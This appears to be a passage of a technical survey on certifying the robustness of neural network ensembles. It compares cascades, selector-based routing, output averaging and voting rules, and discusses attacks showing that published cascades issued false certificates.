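Two simple classifiers, P and Q, behave this way. Each input is a single number, and ε is 1. The cascade tries P first. P predicts "speed limit" for inputs above 0 and "stop sign" for all others. Q uses the same rule with the boundary at 2. The verifier is complete, so a member has a certificate exactly where it is locally robust.

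| | x = 0.5 | x′ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | speed limit, no certificate | speed limit, certificate |
| Q | stop sign, certificate | stop sign, no certificate |
| Cascade | stop sign, certificate from Q | speed limit, certificate from P |

Both certificates are correct. Q predicts "stop sign" everywhere from −0.5 to 1.5, and P predicts "speed limit" everywhere from 0.2 to 2.2. But the cascade gives different predictions at two inputs only 0.7 apart, and it reports a certificate at both.

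This cascade reports a certificate at every input on the line, although only a classifier that always gives the same answer could be locally robust everywhere. The cascade switches from "stop sign" to "speed limit" at 1, so its certificates are false between 0 and 2. P is not robust between −1 and 1, but it has no certificates there. Combining P and Q therefore removes the warning that a missing certificate gives, without shortening the non-robust stretch.

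The cascade can also violate the labelled form of local robustness. Suppose the correct class at x = 0.5 is "stop sign". Q predicts this class throughout the neighbourhood, so P and Q cover each other there. But the cascade selects members for stability, and a stable member can be wrong. P's certificate at 1.2 proves that its prediction doesn't change nearby, but not that the prediction is correct.

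### Attacks on the published cascades

To test whether this happens in practice, Mangal and colleagues attacked the cascades that Wong and colleagues had released. Their attack, CasA, starts from a test image and searches within ε of it for an image that the cascade classifies differently. For most members, this means an image where the member has a certificate for another class and no earlier member has one.

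CasA can skip any member, except the last, that predicts the cascade's class at the original image. Such a member cannot have a certificate for a different class at a neighbouring image, because that certificate would also cover the original image, where the member predicts the cascade's class.

The last member is an exception because Mangal and colleagues define the cascade to return that member's prediction when no member has a certificate. In that case, CasA only has to make the prediction wrong. Some of the attack's success may come from this default, which Wong and colleagues' procedure does not have.

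The table shows four of the 15 cascades tested. All figures are percentages of the test set.

| Dataset and networks | ε | Best single member, certified | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, measured under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 0.1 | 95.54 | 96.33 | 11.17 |
| MNIST, large | 0.3 | 58.02 | 65.50 | 9.65 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 2/255 | 52.65 | 64.87 | 58.15 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 8/255 | 16.04 | 20.83 | 17.15 |

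CasA succeeded on 89 per cent of the images that the first MNIST cascade had classified correctly with a certificate. For the CIFAR-10 cascade with ε = 2/255, the figure was about 10 per cent.

The order of training probably explains why the MNIST cascades did so badly. At ε = 0.1, the first member certifies about 95 per cent of images, so the later members train on the few that remain and may give stable but wrong predictions on ordinary digits. An attacker only has to move an image close enough to the first member's decision boundary that the member can no longer certify it. The first member still predicts the right class there, because its certificate at the original image covers the altered one. But the cascade discards this prediction and uses one from a worse member.

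As with the pruned networks, accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can lower that limit. To save time, Mangal and colleagues' attack, CasA, normally replaces the verifier with a rough substitute based on the gaps between class scores. When they used the real verifier against one MNIST cascade, measured robust accuracy fell from 7.67 to 4.93 per cent.

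The CIFAR-10 results therefore don't show that cascading helped. The best single member's 52.65 per cent is a proven lower limit, while the cascade's 58.15 per cent is a measured upper limit, so the cascade could be either more or less robust than that member. The comparison is conclusive only when the cascade's upper limit is below the member's lower limit, as it is for seven of the 15 cascades, all on MNIST. Mangal and colleagues describe the cascade's figure as "almost always lower", which overstates their results. They could not test the ResNet cascade behind the 63.6 per cent figure, because the released version contained only one network.

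### What makes the selection sound

Either of two conditions guarantees that the system is locally robust at x:

- The system selects the same member throughout the neighbourhood, and that member has a certificate at x.
- The selection may change, but every member that the system can select in the neighbourhood gives the same class wherever it is selected.

An input-output specification with fixed regions needs neither condition, because it constrains the output at each input separately. The routing proof shows that each output lies in Y, whichever member produces it.

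When local robustness is stated in relational form, a member's certificate carries over to the routed system only if the whole neighbourhood lies inside that member's region.

A certificate with a larger radius can help keep a cascade's selection fixed. If a member is robust at x out to 2ε, it is robust out to ε at every x′ within ε of x, because the ε-neighbourhood of x′ lies inside the 2ε-neighbourhood of x. A complete verifier will therefore certify the member at every such x′, so the cascade never moves on to a later member.

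The cascade could still select an earlier member for a nearby input. If Q predicted "stop sign" everywhere, it would be robust at any radius, but the cascade would still use P for inputs above 1. The earlier members must therefore also predict the selected member's class at x. Then none of them can have a certificate for a different class within ε, by the same argument that lets CasA skip members. When both requirements hold, the cascade provably returns the same class throughout the neighbourhood.

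Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, use the doubled radius to prove a statistical guarantee. They train each member on inputs for which no earlier member is robust enough. Suppose that, among the inputs each member is trained for, it is robust at twice the radius on at least a share β and misclassifies at most a share η. After T members, the share of inputs on which an attacker can make the cascade err is at most

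η/β + (1 − β)^T.

The first term covers the members' ordinary mistakes, and the second covers inputs that no member handles robustly. With β = 10 per cent and η = 0.5 per cent, 30 members lower the bound to about 9 per cent. So a cascade of networks that are each robust on only a tenth of their inputs could, in theory, be robust on more than nine tenths.

The assumption about η is hard to meet because it requires each new member to be almost always right on the inputs where all the earlier ones failed. The later members of the MNIST cascades seem to fall far short of that. The theorem bounds the overall error rate but doesn't certify any particular input, so it is compatible with the counterexample from Mangal and colleagues.

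Blum and colleagues also show that the doubled radius can't simply be dropped. They construct a problem where a learner can produce classifiers that are robust at the ordinary radius on half of the inputs, but no learner can guarantee a robust error below 50 per cent.

Mangal and colleagues propose a different solution, a weighted vote that is sound whenever its members' certificates are.

### Certifying the selector as well

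A system can also use a separate selector and prove that the selector's choice doesn't change. *Certify or Predict* (Müller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) combines a network trained for certification with a more accurate network that has no guarantees. The system certifies an input only if it can prove that, throughout the input's neighbourhood, the selector chooses the first network and that network's prediction stays the same. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the system reached 90.1 per cent ordinary accuracy and 27.5 per cent certified robust accuracy. The certified figure is sound, though it is less than half of what Wong and colleagues reported for their cascade.

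*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) extended the design to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its system, ACES, uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common class. If that class wins by a large enough margin, a theorem gives a radius around the image within which the returned class will not change. The margin is estimated from samples, so the certificate can be wrong, with a small probability that the developer sets in advance.

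ACES smooths both the selector and the certified network, and its certified radius is the smaller of their two radii. For example, if the selector's choice is fixed within a distance of 0.8 and the network's prediction within 1.2, the system is certified to 0.8. The selector uses the certified network when that network's class probabilities are concentrated enough, and a threshold sets how strict this test is. In the table, distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

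| Threshold | Ordinary accuracy | Images sent to the certified network | Images for which that choice is certified at radius 1 | Certified robust accuracy at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 45.0% | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 78.0% | 62.8% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 | 57.2% | 100% | 100% | 42.2% |

At a threshold of 0.1, the selector sends 45.0 per cent of images to the certified network, but this choice provably stays the same within radius 1 for only 31.8 per cent of images. The system can't certify the other 13.2 per cent at that radius, even if the network's own predictions are stable. A cascade doesn't reveal this loss because it never checks whether its selection could change.

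Selection also happens inside many current language models. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router in each of many layers picks a few subnetworks, called experts, for each token of text. Changing a few words can change which experts run. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, first tried to certify that the selected experts stay exactly the same, but no input received a certificate when they tested this requirement.

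CertMoE instead defines a larger pool of experts for each layer. It certifies that the router's main choices stay within the pool when a limited number of words change, then certifies the prediction of the model restricted to those pools. This resembles the second condition for sound selection, because the experts may change as long as the final prediction doesn't. The guarantee is probabilistic, with an overall failure probability of 10 per cent in the tests.

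Wang and colleagues attacked the resulting certificates on 100 test inputs per dataset. On a sentiment dataset, using the Qwen1.5-MoE model, their attacks broke 33 per cent of the certificates from an existing smoothing method and 6 per cent of those from CertMoE. The share of inputs with a certificate fell from 94 to 64 per cent. On a news dataset with a different smoothing method, CertMoE barely helped, reducing the share of broken certificates from 17.9 to 17.3 per cent. The shares of broken certificates are lower limits on the shares that are false, because the attacks may have missed some.

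Wang and colleagues blame the router for the broken certificates, but the cause is less clear than in a cascade. A mixture-of-experts model is still a single function from inputs to predictions, and smoothing can certify such a function whatever its internal structure. Both the existing method and CertMoE estimate a constant in their bounds by sampling, which could itself produce false certificates. Some of CertMoE's improvement may also come from issuing fewer certificates and giving them smaller radii, which makes them harder to break.

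## Averaging the members' outputs

Routing and cascades return the output of one member for each input. An averaging ensemble runs every member and returns

F(x) = w₁ N₁(x) + ... + w_k N_k(x),

where the weights are fixed, never negative and add up to 1. For classifiers this is called soft voting, because the ensemble averages the members' scores for each class and predicts the class with the highest average.

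Averaging requires no regions, certificates or runtime checks. The weights are the same for every input, so F can't switch members between neighbouring inputs as a cascade does. But F(x) usually differs from every member's output, so it may violate the specification even where some members satisfy it.

### When the average complies

A convex set contains every weighted average of its points, so if Y is convex and every member complies at x, F(x) lies in Y. Requiring every member to comply at x is a much stronger condition than coverage.

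By the same argument, averaging sometimes cannot repair a violation. If the forbidden outputs (everything outside Y) form a convex set and every member fails at x, then the average fails at x too.

When a set is not convex, the average of outputs in the set can fall outside it. For example, if two members output the scores (5, 6, 0) and (5, 0, 6), the average is (5, 3, 3), so the first score is the highest in the average but in neither member's output.

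- Property 2 of ACAS Xu forbids the first score, for "clear of conflict", from being the highest. (The two advisories left out here can score 0.) Both members comply, because each gives some turn a 6. The average violates the property, because the members rank different turns as worst and averaging pulls both of those scores below 5.
- A labelled robustness requirement might say that the first class must win. Both members are then wrong, and their average is right.

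The ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for ACAS Xu include every combination of these effects. The best advisory is the one with the lowest score.

| Requirement | Properties | Average if every member complies at x | Average if every member fails at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 1 | Complies | Fails |
| "Clear of conflict" must not rank worst (property 2) or best (3 and 4) | 2, 3, 4 | Could fail | Fails |
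| One named advisory must rank best | 5, 6, 9, 10 | Complies | Could comply |
| No strong turn may rank best (7), or only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" may (8) | 7, 8 | Could fail | Could comply |

Property 2 is in the least favourable row. Labelled robustness belongs with properties 5, 6, 9 and 10, where the averaged output always complies on inputs where all the members comply, and sometimes complies where they all fail. Nearly all the published experiments on averaging concern robustness, so they provide little evidence of how it would do on property 2.

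As with REASSURE, a developer can make property 2 suitable for averaging by choosing in advance which turn must outscore "clear of conflict", which limits the outputs to one convex piece of the allowed set. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026), designed for networks that control moving systems, chooses the piece while the system runs. It trains a classifier to estimate which convex piece is nearest to the network's output, then moves the output to the closest point of that piece. If the classifier picks a more distant piece, the output moves further than necessary but still complies. An ensemble could apply the same step to its averaged output.

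Whether averaging preserves a relational specification also depends on whether the set of allowed output pairs is convex. Monotonicity requires the output at the larger input to be at least as high as the output at the smaller one, and any average of pairs that meet this requirement also meets it. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) uses this to save time on models of earthquake damage that add up the outputs of many decision trees. Comparing the whole model at two inputs took 480 seconds, so the paper instead proves monotonicity for each tree.

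Averaging likewise preserves the limit on jumps that the routed system violated. If each member's output changes by at most 0.05 between any two inputs within 0.01 of each other, the averaged output also changes by at most 0.05. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument for language models, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Because this measure is convex in the pair of distributions, rewording a prompt shifts the averaged probabilities by no more than it shifts the members' probabilities on average.

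Averaging does not always preserve the relational form of local robustness, because this form allows any pair of outputs with the same label, whichever label that is. Suppose one member predicts "stop sign" throughout a neighbourhood, with a lead that varies between 1 and 3, and another predicts "speed limit" throughout, with a constant lead of 2. Each member is robust, but their average changes its prediction where the varying lead crosses 2.

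### How large a failure the other members can offset

If some members comply at x and others fail, the result depends on the size of each failure. Take a classifier that should predict class c, and let m_i be member i's score for c minus its score for some rival class. If the weights are equal and only member 1 prefers the rival, the ensemble still ranks c above it exactly when

m₂ + ... + m_k > −m₁.

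For each rival class, the other members' combined surplus must exceed the failing member's shortfall. In the example with three scores, the first class's margin over the second is −1 in one member and 5 in the other, and its margin over the third is 5 and −1, respectively. Both sums are 4, so the average puts the first class ahead of each rival by 2, even though neither member predicts it.

The same condition applies to an upper limit on a single output. In the running example, A(x) = 2 ReLU(−x) and B(x) = 2 ReLU(x) must not exceed 0.8 on [−1, 1]. At x = 0.7, B outputs 1.4, which is 0.6 over the limit, and A outputs 0, which is 0.8 under it. The average is 0.7, which complies. At x = 0.9, B is 1.0 over the limit and A is still only 0.8 under it, so the average fails.

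The average of A and B is |x|, which is too high wherever x is above 0.8 or below −0.8. It fails on 20 per cent of the interval, compared with 30 per cent for each member and 60 per cent for the original network N. Averaging therefore reduces the violations but does not eliminate them, even though at least one member complies at every input. No other weights would eliminate them either. With a weight of w on A, the output is 2w at x = −1 and 2(1 − w) at x = 1, and one of these is always at least 1, which is above the limit of 0.8. The average also halves N's output everywhere, including between −0.4 and 0.4, where N already complied.

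When an ensemble averages raw scores, multiplying all of one classifier's scores by 100 leaves that classifier's own predictions unchanged but lets it override the other members. Converting scores to probabilities before averaging prevents this, because the difference between two probabilities always lies between −1 and 1. Replacing one of k equally weighted members can then change a class's average lead over a rival by at most 2/k. With five members, a class that leads every rival by more than 0.4 on average stays ahead however any one member's output changes. This guarantee needs no verifier, but it applies only to the input for which the leads were computed.

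### Choosing weights to enlarge a certified margin

For local robustness, the average lead has to stay positive throughout a neighbourhood. Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, choose the weights so that a verifier can prove as large a lead as possible. Their method, RobBoost, starts from a fast verifier that bounds each member's lead from below by a linear function. If Δ is the change to the image, member i's lead is at least c_i + L_i · Δ, where c_i is a number and L_i is a list of slopes, one for each pixel. When no pixel changes by more than ε, the ensemble's lead is at least

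Σ w_i c_i − ε ‖Σ w_i L_i‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the slopes.

The average can have a certificate even when no member does, because the members' slopes can cancel. For example, on an image with two pixels and ε = 0.1, two members might both have c = 1, with slopes (8, 4) and (−8, 4). Each member's guaranteed lead is 1 − 0.1 × 12 = −0.2, so neither has a certificate. The average has slopes (0, 4) and a guaranteed lead of 0.6, so it has a certificate. A cascade of these members cannot certify this image, because it can only pass on a certificate that a member already has.

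RobBoost first rescales the members' scores to a similar size. It then adjusts one weight at a time to reduce a loss, summed over the training images and rival classes, that penalises any guaranteed lead below 1. To save time, it ignores images that every member certifies (69.7 per cent of the data on MNIST with ε = 0.3) and images that no member certifies (2.8 per cent). Zhang and colleagues justify leaving out the second group by saying that an ensemble can't improve robustness there, but the two-pixel example shows that it sometimes can.

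They tested RobBoost on 12 small MNIST networks and 11 small CIFAR-10 networks that had undergone certified training. The table shows certified robust accuracy on test images. The last column gives the combined size of the networks that kept a weight above zero, out of 9.1 megabytes for MNIST and 10.0 for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | ε | Equal weights | RobBoost weights | Size with RobBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
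| MNIST | 0.1 | 95.4% | 95.5% | 5.3 MB |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 61.4% | 63.4% | 5.7 MB |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 48.3% | 50.5% | 6.1 MB |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 25.5% | 25.7% | 5.6 MB |

The certificates are sound, but choosing the weights gained about two points at most. The reduction in size may matter more, since the ensemble can drop networks with zero weight. Ordinary accuracy also rose, for example from 61.7 to 65.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. But the ordinary error rates for these ensembles are all multiples of 1/256, so they were probably measured on only 256 images.

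Averaging can also do worse than the best member. In another test, Zhang and colleagues trained five networks of one design, each on a random 80 per cent of the pixels. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the best of the five had a certified robust accuracy of 57.0 per cent, while the equal average reached 56.1 per cent and the RobBoost average 57.2 per cent. Training the members in sequence, each to correct the sum of the earlier ones, raised this accuracy from 60.2 to 65.4 per cent, and most of the gain came from the first two or three members.

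### Training the members to differ

If cancelling slopes is what makes an average robust, training can encourage it directly. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, proved a theorem to support this. Let m be the average lead over a rival class at x, let g be the steepness of the average lead there, and let β limit how quickly each member's slopes can change. For distances measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, the ensemble is robust out to a distance r if every rival class satisfies

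r g ≤ m − β r²,

and it cannot be robust out to r unless every rival satisfies r g ≤ m + β r². A small g requires members that are flat or whose slopes point in different directions, and a large m requires confident ones. Yang and colleagues call diverse gradients and large margins "sufficient and necessary", but the two conditions coincide only when β is zero, which means that the members are linear.

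Ordinary networks have no useful β. Yang and colleagues obtain one through randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image. Averaging a network's probabilities over noise with standard deviation σ gives β = 2/σ². One probability can exceed another by at most 1, so the sufficient condition can't hold for distances above about 0.7σ. Their largest σ was 1, yet their most notable results are for distances of 1.5 and 2. The theorem therefore motivates the training method, but the certificates come from applying ordinary randomised smoothing to the whole ensemble. Each certificate holds with 99.9 per cent confidence.

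The training method, DRT, adds two terms to the loss for each pair of members that both classify a noisy image correctly. One penalises the length of the sum of their slopes, and the other rewards large leads. The table compares a single network, a plain average of three, and an average of three trained with DRT, all using the same form of adversarial training. The figures at distance 0 are close to ordinary accuracy.

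| Dataset | Distance | Single network | Plain average | Average with DRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 68.9% | 71.8% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 21.9% | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| ImageNet | 0 | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.8% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 27.0% | 28.2% | 30.4% |

Plain averaging helps only slightly. DRT adds considerably more at large distances on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it gains about two points at distance 2 and loses more than five at distance 0.

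Yang and colleagues describe the additional training time for DRT as negligible. *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) disputes this, because DRT takes members already trained for, say, 150 passes over the data and trains them for another 150, using more memory. Some of the gain could therefore be due to longer training.

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, found that members can be useful without any special training for diversity. Their networks shared a design and a training method and differed only in the random seed. When noise is added to an image, each network's lead fluctuates, and averaging k networks multiplies the variance of the lead by

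(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k,

where ζ is the correlation between members. If ζ is 0.5, ten members reduce the variance to 55 per cent, and no number of members can reduce it below 50. A steadier lead means that the right class wins on more of the noisy copies, which enlarges the certified radius. Ensembles of 3 to 10 networks had an average certified radius 5 to 21 per cent larger than that of their strongest member.

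This sounds better than the plain averages in the table largely because of the units. A rise from 21.9 to 24.2 per cent is 2.3 percentage points, or a relative gain of about 10 per cent. The variance argument also assumes that the average network is right about the image. If most members are wrong in the same way, averaging makes the wrong prediction more consistent.

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) trains five networks with different amounts of noise and label smoothing, and compares two rules for combining their outputs. The first is an average that weights each member by its certified accuracy on separate validation images. The second is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the members' probability vectors, which a single extreme output can't move far. The geometric median is always a weighted average of the members' outputs, so it also complies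 whenever Y is convex and every member complies.

On CIFAR-10, with σ = 1 and a distance of 1, the weighted average certified 20 per cent of images, the geometric median 18, an older weighted ensemble 16 and a single network 11. At short distances, the geometric median did best when all the members trained with the same amount of noise. With σ = 0.25 and a distance of 0.5, it certified 51 per cent and the older ensemble 46.

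Sadig and colleagues did not test DRT. Their best result on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 1.5 is 15 per cent, about half of what Yang and colleagues reported five years earlier. Sadig and colleagues' single network was also much weaker, at 6 per cent compared with Yang and colleagues' 21.9, so the members' training seems to matter more here than the choice between the two rules.

### When one member fails completely

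In *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles*, Kovács, Gunics and colleagues (2025) tested whether averaging the outputs of five networks still works when one of them fails. They used MNIST digits and five network designs, from a linear classifier to small convolutional networks. To simulate a failure, they replaced one member with a network trained on only seven of the ten digits.

Across 100 random ensembles of each design, a failure lowered average accuracy by at most 0.16 percentage points. In the design with 64 hidden neurons, the average lead over the runner-up fell from 0.95 to about 0.84. Replacing one of five members cannot reverse a lead above 0.4, so the earlier bound would suggest a small loss of accuracy.

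They then used the verifier Marabou to search for any image on which the intact ensemble and the damaged one predict different classes. Each search covered six networks (the four shared members, the original fifth and its replacement), which came to 384 ReLU neurons for the design with 64 hidden neurons. Marabou found a disagreement for most of the ensembles and proved agreement for some. A few of the reported disagreements were false, because the scores differed by less than the solver's tolerance of 0.001. The two convolutional designs required 64,896 and 129,792 ReLU neurons, and the computer ran out of memory every time.

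The disagreements are consistent with the accuracy results, because two classifiers whose boundaries differ even slightly will disagree on some image near a boundary, and that image need not look like a digit. For the same reason, the proofs of agreement are surprising if the search covered all possible images, and Kovács and colleagues don't describe any narrower limit. Their query compares the two ensembles only with each other, so a proof of agreement would not show that either predicts the right digit.

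The accuracy tests and the proofs also combine the members' outputs differently. In the accuracy tests, the ensemble averages probabilities. Marabou can't represent the function that turns raw scores into probabilities, so for the proofs Kovács and colleagues add up the raw scores instead. The two rules can disagree. Suppose three members choose between two classes, and their raw scores favour the first class by 1, 1 and −3. The sum is −1, so the second class wins. Converting the scores to probabilities gives the first class 0.73, 0.73 and 0.05, which average to just over 0.50, so the first class wins. A proof about the summed scores therefore doesn't prove the same property for the ensemble that averages probabilities.

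## Voting, unanimity and refusing to answer

An average can be an output that no member gave. Voting instead treats each member's output as a vote for one answer, such as a class or an advisory, and returns an answer that at least one member chose. Plurality voting returns the answer with the most votes. Majority voting returns an answer only if more than half of the members chose it, and unanimity only if all of them did. Majority voting and unanimity both refuse to answer when no answer has enough votes. (Many papers say "majority vote" when they mean plurality voting. With two possible answers and an odd number of members, there is no difference.)

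### How many members must comply

Majority voting can return a forbidden answer only if more than half of the members chose it, so it never does so when at least half of them comply. Under unanimity, every member would have to choose the forbidden answer, so one compliant member is enough to prevent it. Coverage means that every input in X has at least one compliant member, so an ensemble with coverage never gives a forbidden answer under unanimity.

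Requiring unanimity is useful for labelled local robustness, where the system can't check whether an answer is right, because it needs neither that check nor the list of regions that routing depends on. But the ensemble refuses to answer whenever a single member disagrees, even if all the others are right.

| Rule | Rules out a forbidden answer if | Guarantees an allowed answer if |
|---|---|---|
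| Plurality, with m allowed answers | More than m/(m + 1) of the members comply | The same condition holds |
| Majority | At least half comply | More than half choose the same allowed answer |
| Unanimity | At least one complies | All choose the same allowed answer |

Plurality voting needs so many compliant members because they can split their votes. Properties 3 and 4 of ACAS Xu forbid "clear of conflict" from ranking best and allow any of the four turns. Suppose five versions of a network vote. Two choose "clear of conflict", and the other three choose weak left, weak right and strong left. "Clear of conflict" wins with two votes, although three of the five members comply. Majority voting would refuse to answer here. A system that can check the property while it runs could simply discard the two forbidden votes. (A vote on the best advisory can't enforce property 2, which concerns the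 advisory that ranks worst.)

For a single numerical output, the natural counterpart of a majority vote is the median. If more than half of the outputs lie in an interval, so does the median. In the running example, N and B both output 1.4 at x = 0.7 and A outputs 0, so the median is 1.4, well above the limit of 0.8. B matches N at every positive input and A matches it at every negative one, so the median of the three is identical to N. Wherever N violates the limit, one of A and B complies, but the other matches N and gives the violation a majority. The median therefore fails on 60 per cent of the input interval, as N does, whereas the average of the three fails on 40 per cent.

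Requiring unanimity helps little with numerical outputs, because they rarely match exactly. A and B, for example, agree only at x = 0. If the rule accepted outputs that differ by up to 0.1, coverage would still limit the result to 0.9, but A and B would be that close on only 5 per cent of the interval.

### The counting bound

A developer who has certificates for the individual members can count them. Suppose the vote is guaranteed to be right at an input if at least q members have a certificate for the right answer there, and member i has one on a share c_i of inputs. The average number of certificates per input is then c₁ + ... + c_k. Each guaranteed input uses up at least q of them, so if G is the share of guaranteed inputs, qG can't exceed that average. This gives

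G ≤ (c₁ + ... + c_k) / q.

In an example by Mangal and colleagues, three members each have certificates for 50 of 100 images, and two certificates are enough to decide the vote. The bound is 1.5/2, or 75 per cent. The ensemble reaches it when the first member has certificates for images 1 to 50, the second for 26 to 75, and the third for 1 to 25 and 51 to 75. Each of the first 75 images then has exactly two certificates and the last 25 have none, so every certificate contributes to a decided vote.

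Other arrangements do much worse. If all three members certify the same 50 images, the vote does no better than one member alone. If they all certify the same 25 images and each certifies a different 25 of the remaining 75, the vote is guaranteed on only 25 per cent, half of what each member achieves alone.

When k members each have certificates on a share c of inputs and a bare majority decides, the bound is 2ck/(k + 1), so counting certificates always guarantees a share smaller than 2c. Three members need certificates on an average of two-thirds of X each to guarantee every input in X. If the members must be unanimous, one certified member is enough to prevent a wrong answer, so q = 1. Ten members, each with certificates on a different tenth of the inputs, could then prevent wrong answers on all inputs.

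The same argument limits how often a vote can fail. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) applies it to five voters. A wrong majority needs at least three wrong votes, so the vote's error rate is at most a third of the sum of the five members' error rates, however closely their errors are related. With three voters, a wrong majority needs at least two wrong votes, so the limit is half the sum. N, A and B fail on 60, 30 and 30 per cent of the interval, which gives a limit of 60 per cent, and their median reaches it. Voting can therefore fail more often than the members do on average, which here is 40 per cent.

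A majority vote makes at most twice as many errors as its average member, and *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) notes that some examples reach this limit. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the bound ignores correlations between predictions, which are what make voting powerful. Actual votes often do much better. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), programs written by AI failed on an average of 387 out of a million inputs, and majority votes of three on 131, even though the failures were correlated. For votes of three, the limit is 1.5 times the average, which here would be 581 failures.

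### A sound certificate for a weighted vote

A cascade can issue false certificates because its selected member may change between neighbouring inputs. A vote can also change, so Mangal and colleagues designed a rule that takes this into account. Each member has a fixed weight, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble predicts the class with the largest total weight, whether or not its supporters have certificates. Let C_y be the total weight of the members that predict class y and have a certificate at x, and let U be the total weight of the members with no certificate there. If y is the winning class, the ensemble certifies its prediction when

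C_y > U + C_j for every other class j.

This is sound because y wins on every input within ε of x. The members counted in C_y still vote for y, since their certificates cover these inputs. A rival class j gets at most the votes in C_j plus every uncertified vote, and this total, U + C_j, is less than C_y. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* proves a simple case, in which more than half of an odd number of equally weighted models are robust and agree.

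The rule corrects the earlier cascade of P and Q. At x = 0.5, only Q has a certificate. With equal weights, the condition would require 0.5 to be greater than 0.5, so the vote has no certificate there. The vote has a certificate only for inputs up to −1 or above 3, where both members have certificates and agree.

Soundness here means only that the answer is stable. If all five members in a 2-1-1-1 vote have certificates, the winning class has a certified weight of 0.4 and each rival has 0.2. The ensemble can then certify its answer even if that answer is the one the specification forbids.

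Voting gained nothing in any of the 23 settings that Mangal and colleagues tested. They used the networks from the published cascades, then trained new sets of three networks on the full training data, varying only the randomness in training. They also tried learning the voting weights from data. The table gives certified robust accuracy for two of the settings in each group.

| Members | Dataset and ε | Best member | Equal weights | Learned weights |
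|---|---|---|---|---|
| From cascades | MNIST, 0.1 | 95.54% | 0.01% | 95.54% |
| From cascades | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.43% | 18.58% | 46.43% |
| Trained on all the data | MNIST, 0.1 | 95.61% | 95.56% | 95.54% |
| Trained on all the data | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.43% | 43.48% | 42.35% |

The later members of a cascade learn from the images that earlier members could not certify, so few images have certificates from several members. The learned weights usually gave one network more than 99 per cent of the vote, in effect selecting it. By contrast, the members trained on all the data mostly certified the same images. The three CIFAR-10 networks in the last row did so even though their counting bound is about 70 per cent.

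Randomised smoothing is another way to certify a vote. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) applies it to datasets as large as ImageNet and reports that a change in training modestly increased the certified radius.

### Members trained for different digits

Unanimity works better when the members' certificates don't overlap. In *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, Jonas and Evans (2020) trained such members on MNIST and compared unanimity with averaging and majority voting. Each member classifies all ten digits but is trained to be robust on only some of them. In the two-member ensembles, for example, one network might be robust on even digits and the other on odd digits. Some ensembles instead grouped digits that an attacker can easily make a network confuse with one another.

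An image counts as certified under unanimity if at least one member has a certificate for the correct digit. For averaging, Jonas and Evans combined the members into one large network and verified that network directly. The radius was 0.1, and the verifier was sound but incomplete.

| Members | Average: certified | Average: errors | Unanimity: certified | Unanimity: errors | Unanimity: rejected |
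|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, robust for all digits | 72.7% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Two, even and odd digits | 75.9% | 3.3% | 74.7% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| Two, similar digits together | 78.1% | 3.0% | 77.3% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Five, similar digits together | 84.3% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| Five, digits that differ by 5 | 85.3% | 1.7% | 84.1% | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| Ten, one digit each | 85.6% | 1.5% | 85.4% | 0.1% | 9.7% |

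(The figures in the first row are for the single network on its own, and errors and rejections are on unaltered images.)

Specialisation helps because each member has an easier task. The network trained to protect images of the digit 3 had certificates for 84.2 per cent of them, which is 8.5 per cent of all images. Ten such members, each certifying different images, would certify about 85 per cent of all images, and the ten-member ensemble certified 85.4 per cent.

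Under a majority vote, the same specialisation is a disadvantage. Jonas and Evans could certify "almost no" images for a five-member majority, which requires three certificates per image. The member trained to protect 0 and 5 had certificates for 16.7 per cent of all images. If the other four did equally well, at most 5 × 16.7/3, or about 28 per cent, of images could have three certificates. The actual result was far lower, presumably because an image of a 3 has a certificate from the member trained to protect 3s and rarely from any other. Some of the uncertified votes may still have been robust, since counting certificates can miss robustness that only a joint proof would find.

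The certified figure for unanimity reflects a weaker guarantee than the single network's. A certificate for unanimity proves that the ensemble never gives a wrong answer to an altered image within the radius, but an attacker may still be able to force it to refuse, whereas the single network's certificate proves that it answers every such image correctly. The averaging ensemble always answers, so its 85.6 per cent is more comparable with the single network's 72.7. But it uses ten networks of the same size, and the single network was a weak baseline, since the best single MNIST network in the cascades of Wong and colleagues had reached about 95 per cent at the same radius two years earlier.

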